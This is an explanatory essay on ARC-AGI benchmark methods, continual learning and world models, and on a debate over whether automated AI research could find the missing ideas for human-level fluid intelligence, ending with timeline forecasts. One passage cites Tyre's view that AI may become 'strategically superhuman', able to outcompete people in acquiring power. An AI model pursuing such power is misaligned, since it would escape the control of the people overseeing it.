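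Later systems also improve their programs after a failure. ARC Prize gave second place in its 2025 paper awards to SOAR, which trains a language model on its own search attempts and solves up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with open models. The company Imbue has Gemini 3.1 Pro produce variations on promising programs, keeps the best and repeats the process. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) reports that this method solved 95.1% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $8.71 each, but cautions that the model may have seen those puzzles in training.

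AlexNot does without neural networks altogether. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built it to find out how far AI can get without deep learning. It searches for the program that gives the shortest total description of the examples:

total length = length of the program + length of the corrections

Suppose a puzzle has three example outputs of 25 cells, each in one of ten colours. Listing every cell takes 75 × log₂ 10, or about 249 bits. A 60-bit program that turns the inputs into the right outputs needs no corrections, so the total is 60. A 30-bit program that gets six cells wrong needs about 9.4 bits per correction to specify the cell and its colour, for a total of about 86. The 60-bit program has the smaller total because it captures a pattern that the shorter one misses.

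AlexNot solves 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%), using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. That score is low, but it shows that some of these puzzles can be solved without learned knowledge, using only what the programmers built in. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's 2025 system, scored 31.53%, and concluded that the two approaches work better together, but the evidence for this is weak. In Nguyen and Trinh's tests, NVARC's released model averaged 28.96% by itself, and scores from identical runs of such systems had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so the gain of 2.6 points could easily be luck.

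### Training on the puzzle in front of the model

Advocates of test-time training think it is a mistake to keep a model's weights fixed when a problem follows a rule that the model never met in training. The ARChitects and NVARC both won with methods of this kind. For a puzzle with three examples, a typical version works like this:

1. The software hides the output of one example and asks the model to predict it from the other two. Doing this for each example in turn gives three practice puzzles.
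2. It rotates and reflects them into eight orientations and shuffles the colours ten ways, which gives 240. If shapes fall to the bottom in the original, they fall sideways after a quarter turn, but the rule is still consistent within each puzzle.
3. It trains the model briefly on these 240 puzzles. To save memory, it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter.
4. The model proposes many answers to the real question. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one system that generates about 180.
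5. The software checks how probable the model finds each answer in different orientations. A correct answer should look probable in all of them, while a lucky guess may look probable in only one.
6. It submits the best two answers and deletes the adapter.

The adapter in the third step replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. NVARC's adapters have rank 256, so B has 256 columns and A has 256 rows. For a square matrix with 2,560 rows, the software trains 1.3 million numbers instead of 6.6 million.

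NVARC's 2025 entry cost only about 20 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025). But before any test-time training, NVARC's developers had trained the model on 3.26 million variations of real and synthetic puzzles, so it was already well practised when it started each new one. The software also deletes the adapter after every puzzle, so the system can't use what it learned from one puzzle to solve the next.

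### Very small networks

Language models may need their size mostly to store knowledge, so a far smaller network might reason just as well by processing a problem many times. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's first 2025 paper award, keeps a draft answer and a separate scratchpad. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the scratchpad several times based on the puzzle, the draft and the scratchpad's current contents, then revises the draft. Training scores the draft after every round, so the network learns to improve wrong answers.

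CompressARC goes further and does no training before it receives a puzzle. It starts with random weights and adjusts them to make the description of that one puzzle as short as possible, much as AlexNot does with programs. The network fills in the missing output grid for the test question with whatever fits the shortest description it has found. *ARC Prize 2025* (2025), a summary of the competition, reports that the network has 76,000 weights, less than a ten-thousandth as many as a small language model.

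| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20–34% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant's model | 75 million | 76% | 17% |
| An entry in the 2026 competition | 76 million | not reported | 35.69% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. The last entry still stands out because, according to Faisal, its developers trained it from scratch, without pretraining on text. It also has about a fiftieth as many weights as NVARC's model, which won the previous year with 24.03% on a different set of hidden puzzles.

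Repeated processing has since reached general-purpose models. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026) describes Inkling 2 Mini, a language model from Thinking Machines with 24 layers. Every token passes through the middle 12 layers three times, so the model applies 48 layers of computation with the weights of 24. In a research version, going from one pass to three increased the time horizon, a measure of how long a task the model can manage, from 16 to 37 seconds for problems solved without written reasoning. On a test of logical steps, performance kept improving up to ten passes, though the model had trained with at most five. Inkling 2 Mini still depends on ordinary pretraining, and it scores 49.3% on ARC-AGI-2, much lower than larger models without an announced loop.

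### How scores rose from 24% to 91%

Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition with help from Simon Frieder, founder of the nonprofit Fields Model Initiative in Vienna. The initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), reports that their system used open-source AI to infer the rule of each puzzle, and that four of the 3,543 teams scored above 85%. Faisal credits the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and adaptation at test time, which are broadly the ideas behind program search and test-time training.

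Nguyen and Trinh entered several systems in the same competition and measured what each change contributed. Their best score was 56.67%. They first trained NVARC's model further on 1,920 real puzzles and improved its scheduling, which raised its average from 28.96% to 33.06%. They also generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 different rules, but training on these didn't help. The rules may have been too unlike ARC's. For example, the output had the same dimensions as the input in only 10% of the synthetic examples, compared with 70% of those in the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

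General-purpose reasoning models did better. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, scores 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 without a time limit, well above the previous year's winning score. Nguyen and Trinh's first version scored 26.81% within twelve hours. They then trained it on 1,036 of its own correct solutions and changed how it used its time, so that every question got one long attempt before any got a second. After each answer, the model wrote a Python program, and the software checked it on the examples. A program that passed was usually right, so its output made a good second answer. The score rose to 44.03%, mostly because of the new procedure.

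The 56.67% came from a larger Qwen model that uses only a few of its specialised parts, called experts, for each token. Nguyen and Trinh deleted 216 of the 512 experts in every layer, which freed enough memory for the model to work on more puzzles at once. They also gave the model a tool for checking programs.

Better open models therefore probably explain a good part of the rise since 2025. But Chen's system had three minutes per puzzle and scored 91.25%, more than twice what Qwen3.8-27B achieves without a time limit, so Chen's methods presumably mattered too.

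The competition on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, suggests something similar. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Chen's team came second, 1.4 points behind. Tufa's earlier entry, the Duck, had an open Qwen model with 27 billion weights write and run Python code while it played. ARC Prize reports that the team credited its gains to better models and to showing the model the board as an image, and found that hand-made tools made the model play worse. All three winners of the next interim prize built on the Duck's harness, according to *When the harness decides success* (2026).

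*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which won the 2026 paper award, also uses a simple method. It saves every observation, action and result to a file that the model can search with code. In one game, the model wrote a simulator, replayed its past moves in it and corrected a rule when the predictions didn't match what had happened. Adding the file to the same coding agent raised its scores on the public games by 16 to 21 points, depending on the model. Extra note-taking tools added little. In NetHack, a much longer dungeon game, the method raised scores to as much as 2.2 times those of the agent without the file. This is better evidence that the method generalizes than another ARC score would be, though models already know NetHack's rules from their training data.

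### General ability or one puzzle format

The small systems depend heavily on ARC's format. Cognizant's model represents each cell's position in two dimensions and trains only on ARC puzzles. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) also trains an image model only on ARC data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trains a small transformer in an hour and a half on the training puzzles and the examples from the test puzzles. He notes that every concept the test puzzles require also appears in the training puzzles. His model's score falls to 7% on ARC-AGI-2, and the scores of the other small systems tested on both fall just as steeply, although the format is identical. These systems evidently perform much better on familiar concepts than on new combinations of them.

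The designs may be more general than the trained systems. The Tiny Recursive Model's design also solves 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus, but only after separate training on Sudokus. Case and Danger made another version of AlexNot that recovers known equations in physics, biology and business from sparse data. A person can use the same mind for all these problems, whereas these designs rely on people to choose the building blocks or training data each time, so people do part of the adapting.

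A stronger objection from supporters of scaling is that general-purpose models reached similar scores without most of these designs. GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Special methods have also tended to lead for only a few months. In December 2025, the company Poetiq reached 54% with a system that repeatedly improved Gemini 3 Pro's answers, while the best commercial model alone scored 37.6%. By early February, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 54.2% without such a system. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) then reached 72.9%, at $38.99 per puzzle, by generating many candidate answers and judging the reasoning behind them. GPT-5.6 passed that score in July.

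Advocates of new algorithms can reply that the general-purpose models absorbed their ideas. Reasoning models try an approach, check it and revise it, which is a form of search, and many now write and run programs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the ARC Prize Foundation expects the best ideas from harnesses to move into the models, as happened with written reasoning. If so, the ideas were right but didn't require a separate kind of machine. The competitions also had a much smaller budget, so a fair comparison would give both approaches the same computing power.

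Either way, these puzzles and games last minutes or hours, so high scores on them are weak evidence of fluid intelligence over longer periods. The remaining proposals are meant to produce that long-run ability.

### Weights that keep changing

In continual learning, a system keeps updating its weights while people use it, so it can use what it learns from one job in the next. The main obstacle is forgetting. The same weights store many skills, so a change that improves one can damage others.

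In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025), a model wrote notes on a new passage and then trained on them. Reinforcement learning rewarded notes that led to better answers later. The model then correctly answered 47% of questions about passages it could no longer see, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages themselves. But as it trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones. *Nested Learning* (Google, 2025) proposes to limit this forgetting by letting some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly. Reinforcement learning also seems to cause less forgetting than training on written examples, though one study found severe forgetting over a long series of tasks.

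The obvious alternative is to leave the weights alone and keep notes. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, compare the two directly. Their learner works through 200 problems based on 25 ARC-AGI-1 rules. The rules return after gaps, always with new grids, so old answers are useless. Each example the learner requests costs one point, as does each wrong answer, and failing a problem costs 16. After the 200 problems, the researchers freeze the learner and test it on familiar rules and on 100 new ones. They measure how much it saves compared with the same learner starting from nothing:

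share saved = (cost without experience − cost with experience) ÷ cost without experience

Keeping notes produced no measurable savings for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, even on familiar rules. Notes written by a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, didn't help either until both models were given explicit instructions to store a tested program for each rule. Qwen then saved 34% on familiar rules but still nothing measurable on new ones. In another run, the researchers updated Qwen's weights to imitate GLM's moves, and Qwen saved 57% on familiar rules and 29% on new ones. When it learned from two users' problems at once, it saved about 40% on new rules.

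Part of the gain came from learning to use the harness, which Qwen could hardly do before training. It initially solved 18 of the 100 new problems with the harness, compared with 31 in a simpler setup. Training raised the harness score to about 50, so the model also got better at the puzzles themselves. A more serious limitation is that Qwen learned by copying a stronger model. The best models have no stronger model to copy, and the researchers' first attempts to train without one failed.

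The notes also failed partly because of poor design. One harness showed only six notes per problem and selected them without information about which rule was coming. With expert instructions, GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's newer models, saved 62% to 72% on familiar rules just by keeping notes and programs. But no harness produced a measurable saving on new rules, so at least for these models, notes preserved solutions without improving the ability to find new ones.

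### Learning a model of the world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs, thinks language models lack a world model, an internal model that predicts the effects of actions. He wants machines to learn one mainly by watching, as infants do.

LeCun also disputes the idea that children learn from little data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, as he estimates, the child has taken in about 115 trillion bytes, nearly twice the roughly 60 trillion bytes of text used in the first training stage of the largest K2-Horizon model. The comparison supports his argument less than it seems to, because most of what a child sees is repetitive, and blind children also learn to reason well.

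Predicting every pixel of a video would waste effort on details such as moving leaves. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary instead. One network, E, summarises the visible part of a video, x. Another, P, predicts the summary of the hidden part, y. Training reduces the error:

error = distance between P(E(x)) and E(y)

A network could reduce the error to zero without learning anything useful by giving every input the same summary. V-JEPA 2, Meta's 2025 model, makes this harder by using a slowly changing copy of E to produce the target summaries.

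Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train it to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. Given a picture of the goal, the system predicts the outcomes of many sequences of movements, picks the one that ends closest to the goal, makes the first movement and plans again. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is good sample efficiency for a robot, but the tasks were short and simple, and the result doesn't show that the method would lead to abstract reasoning.

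Language models can also build a kind of world model by writing it as code. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes a program to predict the next state of an ARC-AGI-3 game, corrects the program after every wrong prediction and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games this way, compared with 38.3% when OpenAI only let it keep its reasoning. World models therefore seem as useful as LeCun believes, but a language model can build one during play, at least in simple games. Code is less suited to modeling a kitchen or a crowded street, where nobody can write down exact rules.

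### A core algorithm still to be found

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that human intelligence rests on a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. In his view, language models don't use it, and making them larger won't produce it.

He argues partly from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Its circuits look broadly similar throughout, and a region can take on new work. For example, the visual areas of blind people process Braille. This suggests one general way of learning instead of many specialised ones. The genome also limits how complicated the algorithm can be, because it holds less than 800 megabytes of information, much of it unrelated to the brain.

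Byrnes also points out that people invented language, farming and science without an earlier civilisation to copy. Language models owe much of their skill to imitating human text. Byrnes thinks the real test is whether a group of AI systems could keep building new fields of knowledge for centuries without more material from humans.

A simple algorithm could still need elaborate support. Byrnes thinks older parts of the brain supply innate drives, such as curiosity and the wish for approval, that influence what people learn. Transformers are simple too, and their training method works for text, images and proteins, so simplicity alone doesn't show that language models have the wrong algorithm. The mathematical proofs of 2026 also count against the strongest version of his view, because models produced new and decisive ideas. Byrnes can reply that the models learned mathematics from human work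 and practised with automatic checking. His theory has produced no working system to compare with language models, so the case for it rests on neuroscience and on what those models still can't do.

### Predictions that differ from those of scaling

| Proposal | Its prediction | What supporters of scaling would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Program search | On exact but unfamiliar rules, added search keeps its advantage over even the largest plain models | The advantage shrinks as models improve |
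| Test-time training and continual learning | Over months of work, models that update their weights pull ahead of frozen models with notes | Longer prompts and better notes close the gap |
| Recursion and compression | A tiny network can master a new kind of puzzle without pretraining | Mastery requires size and broad pretraining |
| LeCun's world models | Training on video lets machines learn physical tasks from far less practice than language models need, however large | Large models trained on text and images catch up |
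| Byrnes's core algorithm | Language models stall where they have neither human examples nor checkable answers | They keep improving there too, though perhaps slowly |

The ARC-AGI-2 results fit the scaling column in the first row, since each special method soon lost its lead. But the models that caught up had learned to search and write code, so the results don't clearly separate the effect of scale from that of new algorithms. A better test would bar both approaches from using tools and compare them at equal cost.

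The second row matters most for work, and researchers could test it now. Continual-ARC has harder versions based on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, which leave more room for strong models to improve. If a frozen frontier model with good notes became much better at rules it had never seen, the case for changing the weights would be considerably weaker. If only the models with changing weights improved, developers would need an algorithm that produces the same gain without relying on a stronger teacher or making the model forget what it had learned.

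## Whether AI with weak fluid intelligence could invent the missing ideas

If human-level fluid intelligence requires new algorithms, AI systems might help find them. They already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, and they may soon do most of the work of AI research. But finding a better way to learn seems to be the sort of unfamiliar problem that requires fluid intelligence, which these systems would still lack.

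In 2026, three people argued about this in the comments on a post by Greenblatt. The post explains that AI can seem very smart, because its broad knowledge makes up for modest fluid intelligence, and still fail to automate hard work. Greenblatt still expects AI to reach the fluid intelligence of top human experts, and Benson-Tilsen asked why he was so confident. Greenblatt answered briefly and left the discussion, which Eli Tyre, who briefs policymakers about AI, continued at much greater length.

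### Tyre's three possibilities

Tyre thinks that at least one of these claims is probably true:

- AI doesn't need fluid intelligence to become "strategically superhuman", which roughly means able to outcompete people in acquiring power.
- Agents based on language models will develop fluid intelligence on their current path, with the help of some not very clever ideas.
- One or two breakthroughs are missing, and armies of AI engineers will speed up their discovery.

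When Benson-Tilsen asked, Tyre gave the three claims rough probabilities of 80%, 40% and 30%. The second and third claims exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to 70%, while the first can be true alongside either. Tyre calls the numbers guesses and says he can't easily tell a world missing one key idea from a world that only needs more engineering.

The third claim grants that something is missing. The argument for it has two premises and a conclusion:

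1. AI will automate routine research, such as writing code, running experiments and trying obvious variations.
2. Progress in deep learning comes mostly from this kind of routine trial and error.
3. Automated research will therefore probably find the missing mechanism.

Tyre supports the second premise with the field's joke that research advances by "grad-student descent", in which students try one change after another, much as gradient descent adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. There would be far more AI agents than students, and they would work much faster. Tyre doesn't assume that the agents would have the decisive idea by themselves. Once AI has taken over the routine work, he expects many of the world's best scientists to turn to whatever is still missing, because the rewards for finding it would be enormous.

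### The charge of circularity

Tyre's paraphrase of Benson-Tilsen's objection is the clearest version of it. According to this paraphrase, inventing a machine with fluid intelligence is a prime example of research that needs deep new concepts. An AI that mainly applies stored knowledge can't supply those concepts, so improvements in such AI tell us almost nothing about when fluid intelligence will arrive. Benson-Tilsen accepted the first part as a fair approximation, though he wouldn't have used those words.

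Benson-Tilsen writes that whatever language models automate soon "probably isn't the stuff that makes AGI". He says Tyre's argument would have worked equally well for the Industrial Revolution, compilers or the internet. Each freed people to think about other things and probably did bring AGI closer, but nobody could have derived a date from that. Tyre replies that many discoveries still lay ahead then, but perhaps only one or two do now. Here Tyre assumes much of what Benson-Tilsen disputes, since Benson-Tilsen sees no good evidence that so few are left.

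In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis raises a similar objection. He grants that deep learning research may well be easy to check automatically, but argues that training AI on it would produce a system that makes today's kinds of improvement at superhuman speed. That won't help if those kinds of improvement don't lead to fluid intelligence.

Greenblatt can see why his argument looks circular but denies that it is. He expects that by the time AI automates AI research, it will learn over a few months about as well as somewhat weaker human scientists, at least on the relevant tasks. This AI would have some fluid intelligence, though less than the best people. He also thinks a very large amount of research like today's would probably be enough to close the gap.

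A process can also create an ability that it doesn't have. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and gradient descent produced in-context learning, which no developer designed. Benson-Tilsen accepts the example of evolution but points out how much searching it did, over a vast stretch of time and with detailed feedback on how well each design worked. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he predicts that trying to repeat this on computers would at first produce basically nothing, and that making it work would itself take a lot of engineering and new ideas.

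So despite the objection, AI with weak fluid intelligence might still find the missing ideas, but it would have to make up for its lack of insight with a larger search. The dispute is about how large that search would be.

Greenblatt also estimated how much each of his reasons contributes to his view:

| Reason | Weight |
|---|---|
| Trends suggest that AI will automate today's kind of AI research | 50% |
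| Armies of automated researchers would then find a way to human-level fluid intelligence | 25% |
| Trends in fluid intelligence itself point towards the human level | 25% |

These are shares of importance, not probabilities, and he warns that they might change if he thought about them longer. If the circularity objection to the second reason is right, it weakens more than that reason's quarter of the case, because the first reason depends on the second. Automating today's research leads to fluid intelligence only if the automated researchers can find the missing ideas. The objection wouldn't affect the third reason, which doesn't require AI to invent anything.

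### How far knowledge can replace fluid intelligence

Tyre's main reply to the objection is that crystallized intelligence can largely substitute for fluid intelligence. He thinks most people who reason about new problems at work would do as well or better with a huge memory of similar cases. A mechanic who has never seen a certain fault has to work out its cause, but one who remembered a hundred thousand repairs would probably recognise it. Similarly, an AI that had seen the results of a million experiments might predict which change to a model will help, without understanding why.

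Benson-Tilsen distinguishes general intelligence from the performances it produces. People become skilled at their work by using their general intelligence, or by copying others who used theirs. A language model can copy the performances from text without acquiring whatever produced them, so its skill and knowledge are weaker evidence of intelligence than a person's would be. Tyre mostly agrees, but he thinks more of the models' skill comes from reinforcement learning than from copying.

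Tyre and Benson-Tilsen both accept that many tasks turned out to need less general intelligence than they had expected, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* gives the example of the SAT, a university entrance exam. Its author once thought that a machine with human-level scores would be an AGI, but models now do very well on the exam while remaining mediocre at many other tasks. Tyre infers that tasks in general need less intelligence than people thought, and that AI research is probably no exception. Benson-Tilsen infers that tasks differ greatly in how much they need, so success at programming is little evidence of an ability to invent new concepts.

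Knowledge substitutes well for fluid intelligence when a new problem resembles recorded ones. The record of AI research contains thousands of small improvements to neural networks, but no machine that learns a job as efficiently as a person. An AI that knows all the existing techniques would have a large advantage over any human researcher if such a machine can be built by combining them, but a smaller advantage if it requires a concept that nobody has written down.

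### How much AI research AI already does

The first premise, that AI will automate routine research, is already coming true. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Part of the increase may have come from researchers handing over different tasks.

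The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines three figures for specific tasks with three for broader categories, which come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
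| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The lowest figure is for engineering, which doesn't obviously require deep insight. So in October 2026 agents were still failing at a lot of work that Tyre would call routine, although that might soon change if progress continued at that year's pace.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, Anthropic proposes to track how much of its research and development is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. At the next and highest level, an AI would find the problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without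 human involvement. Claude had not reached that level in any area Anthropic measured.

Who has the ideas matters most for the circularity objection. OpenAI asked its researchers where their ideas came from, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes the answers. The pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea himself but said it only began to work after Codex suggested a change. For both models, the researchers responsible for later training stages and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

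These recollections count against the view that current AI contributes nothing original to research, but they come from only a few people, and an idea that improves pretraining may be far smaller than one that changes how machines learn. Benson-Tilsen has said that he would be impressed if AI regularly produced new concepts that people went on to use in science or industry. An insight used in a leading model comes closer to this than a completed coding task, but one or two cases are too few to count as regular.

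OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents wrote. This is weak evidence about how much the agents contribute to planning, because a decision that shapes months of work can fit in one sentence. The report also states that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, which is more informative.

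### Why the unautomated part sets the pace

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speed-up from accelerating only part of a job. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Suppose routine work takes up 80% of the time spent on AI research, and AI makes it instantaneous while the other 20% takes as long as before. Research would be five times as fast (1 ÷ 0.2). A ten-year project would take two years, and shortening it further would require speeding up the non-routine work. If the routine work became only ten times as fast, research would be about 3.6 times as fast.

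By the same formula, if the 26% of work that Anthropic says Claude led had become instantaneous and nothing else had changed, research would have become only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helped with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

In its September report, OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck. It names computing power as another limit. Benson-Tilsen thinks the unautomated part of the research contains nearly everything that matters for AGI, and he expects a speed-up of perhaps 1.5 to 2 times.

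Even the fivefold speed-up assumes that researchers can use all the time they save. Suppose a researcher spends four days a week on routine work and one on ideas and judgement. Automation frees the four days, but if she can do only two days of good thinking a week, her progress doubles instead of growing fivefold. Benson-Tilsen similarly doubts that freed talent can simply move to harder problems.

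Tyre's scenario could exceed the fivefold limit in two ways. First, Amdahl's calculation assumes that the same number of people do the remaining 20% of the work, whereas Tyre imagines a quarter of the world's PhDs in mathematics and computer science working on the problem. Second, AI could get better at that 20%. One researcher in OpenAI's November survey had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in generating ideas for much longer.

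### Whether past advances came from insight or trial and error

The second premise is about past advances in AI. Tyre says he thought of several of the field's big steps years before companies made them work, even though he is not an AI researcher. These included training a larger version of GPT-2 on more data, having models practise on automatically generated mathematics and programming problems, and putting a model in a simple harness to make an agent. But he doubts he could have invented attention, the central mechanism of the transformer.

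The transformer is a mixed case. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by Google researchers, introduced it, but attention already existed as an addition to older networks. Another commenter in the discussion argues that removing the other components to see what happens was a fairly ordinary experiment, though the researchers carried it out well. On this account, the insight came earlier, with attention, and trial and error showed how much could be built on it. An automated researcher with good knowledge of the field could plausibly have gone from attention to the transformer, but it is less clear whether it could have invented attention.

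Training models to reason seems to have depended more on careful experiment than on a new idea. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt says that reinforcement learning on written reasoning could probably have produced interesting results in mathematics even with GPT-3. Patel, the host, asks why it took so long, given that many researchers were trying to make models reason in 2022. Greenblatt blames bugs, badly chosen settings and too little computing power to make up for imperfect methods. If he is right, the basic idea was easy to find but hard to implement well, and AI can do a large amount of implementation work.

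Patel's counterexample is scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves with size and data. They changed how researchers across the field think about training, and it would be hard to reward an AI for inventing something like them. Greenblatt replies that scaling laws are quick to explain, while the deepest concepts in mathematics take a long time to understand. He considers machine learning a shallow field where steady improvement and a feel for experiments matter more than profound ideas.

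But an idea that is easy to explain can still be hard to find. Natural selection takes a few minutes to explain, yet naturalists had most of the relevant facts for decades before anyone put them together. The history of AI research is also a biased sample, because it includes only the advances that researchers' methods could reach. It would look much the same even if trial and error couldn't find human-level fluid intelligence. Patel suspects that the easy discoveries will have run out by 2030. Greenblatt grants that this could be right, though he expects the later work to be mostly more complicated engineering.

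Benson-Tilsen also thinks the simple ideas mostly extracted abilities that were already present in human text, so their success shows how much the text contained, not how close researchers are to building the intelligence that produced it. Tyre answers that models now improve by practising on generated problems, which no human text contains. The mathematical proofs of 2026 support Tyre, because they include decisive steps that no person had written down. They are weaker evidence that AI can found a new theory. When Patel raised this in August, Greenblatt agreed that nothing so far compared with the invention of group theory, a foundation of modern algebra, but he saw small new constructions as an early stage of the same ability.

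### If several deep ideas are missing

In his essay, Benson-Tilsen holds what he calls the "conceptual AGI" view, that people will first build AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence, comparable to gradient descent, probability distributions or universal computation. In this view, great thinkers have to find these ideas, many of which depend on earlier ones. He believes, though not very strongly, that some are still missing, and he has almost no idea how many.

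Benson-Tilsen uses this view to answer a popular argument, which he takes from an interview with the researcher Carl Shulman. The argument is that computing power for AI is growing unusually fast, so each year covers more of the range in which AGI might become possible. He replies that this works only if every necessary input is growing, and the number of people thinking deeply about intelligence isn't growing nearly as fast. He is also unconvinced by the feeling that nothing stands in the way of AGI any longer, since a bridge doesn't hold weight just because nothing prevents it from doing so.

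To model the time remaining, he suggests starting from Erlang distributions, which describe the wait for several events that happen one after another. The table gives the chance of finding all the missing ideas within ten years if each takes five years on average and work on the next can start only when the previous one is complete.

| Missing ideas | Today's pace | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
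|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 98% | more than 99% |
| 2 | 59% | 91% | more than 99% |
| 5 | 5% | 37% | 97% |
| 10 | less than 0.1% | 1% | 54% |

The five-year average is made up, but the pattern doesn't depend much on it. If one or two ideas are missing, as Tyre supposes, researchers need little help from automation. If ten are missing, a twofold speed-up makes almost no difference within the decade, while a fivefold one raises the chance of success to about even. The speed-up has to be in finding ideas, so faster coding alone wouldn't justify using a column further right.

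Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, defends the more optimistic view in Benson-Tilsen's dialogue with him, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* A participant in an earlier debate had compared improving AI to whack-a-mole, because fixing each known weakness of language models would only reveal others. Demski replies that researchers can keep fixing weaknesses for as long as they like, because a failed experiment does them little harm. He adds that they don't have to fix every weakness themselves, because AI can take over once it is good enough at research, even if it still has weaknesses that people don't.

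Demski also doubts that poor sample efficiency is a deep limitation. He cites the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. They changed the transformer architecture somewhat, trained repeatedly on the same text, and reached roughly the level of GPT-2. This shows that ordinary tinkering can greatly reduce the text a model needs. But most of the gap between models and people remains, because GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, while a person with the same experience of language can also hold a conversation and learn a trade.

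### Whether researchers can keep score

Trial and error works much better when a researcher can measure partial success, which Greenblatt thinks is easier in machine learning than in mathematics. Someone trying to train a model twice as fast can see when she is halfway there, which is often impossible for someone trying to prove a theorem. Improvements in machine learning also tend to add up instead of interfering with each other. Companies can therefore train AI on small research tasks, such as building the best possible tiny language model with a few chips, and Greenblatt expects much of the resulting skill to carry over to larger projects.

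Patel suggests a task of this kind for long-run fluid intelligence. A company could ask an AI to build a small model that gets better the more it plays the same game, and reward any method that works. The score could be Continual-ARC's measure of how much effort past experience saves on later problems. If tasks like these capture what people do when they learn a job, AI could make progress on inventing fluid intelligence by trying to improve a score, without needing to understand intelligence.

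One reason for caution, from Benson-Tilsen's essay, is that a method can be a genuine example of a powerful idea and still lack most of that idea's power. For example, people sometimes liken AlphaZero's self-play to evolution or children's play, but he considers both far richer. A small model that learns one game quickly might likewise use a trick that is useless for learning a profession.

Researchers would find this out by testing the method in a large model, where trial and error is most expensive. Greenblatt says decisions about very large experiments are the hardest part of AI research to check, because companies can run only a few such experiments. Smaller trial runs can make those decisions easier, but only if their results predict what happens at large scale. Otherwise, an automated laboratory could find hundreds of learning methods that work in small models and still have to guess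 which one to test in the next large training run.

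## Forecasts of when human-level fluid intelligence arrives

Forecasters looking at the same AI systems predict human-level AI anywhere from 2027 to about 2075. Much of the gap comes from whether they believe it will emerge from scale or require new algorithms, but they are also forecasting different events.

### From a route to a date

A forecaster can give each possible route a weight, estimate the chance of human-level fluid intelligence by 2030 if that route is the right one, and multiply the two. She then adds the results for all the routes to get her overall forecast.

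| Case | Weight | Chance by 2030 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| One or two ideas are missing | 35% | 40% | 14% |
| Many ideas are missing | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 44.5% |

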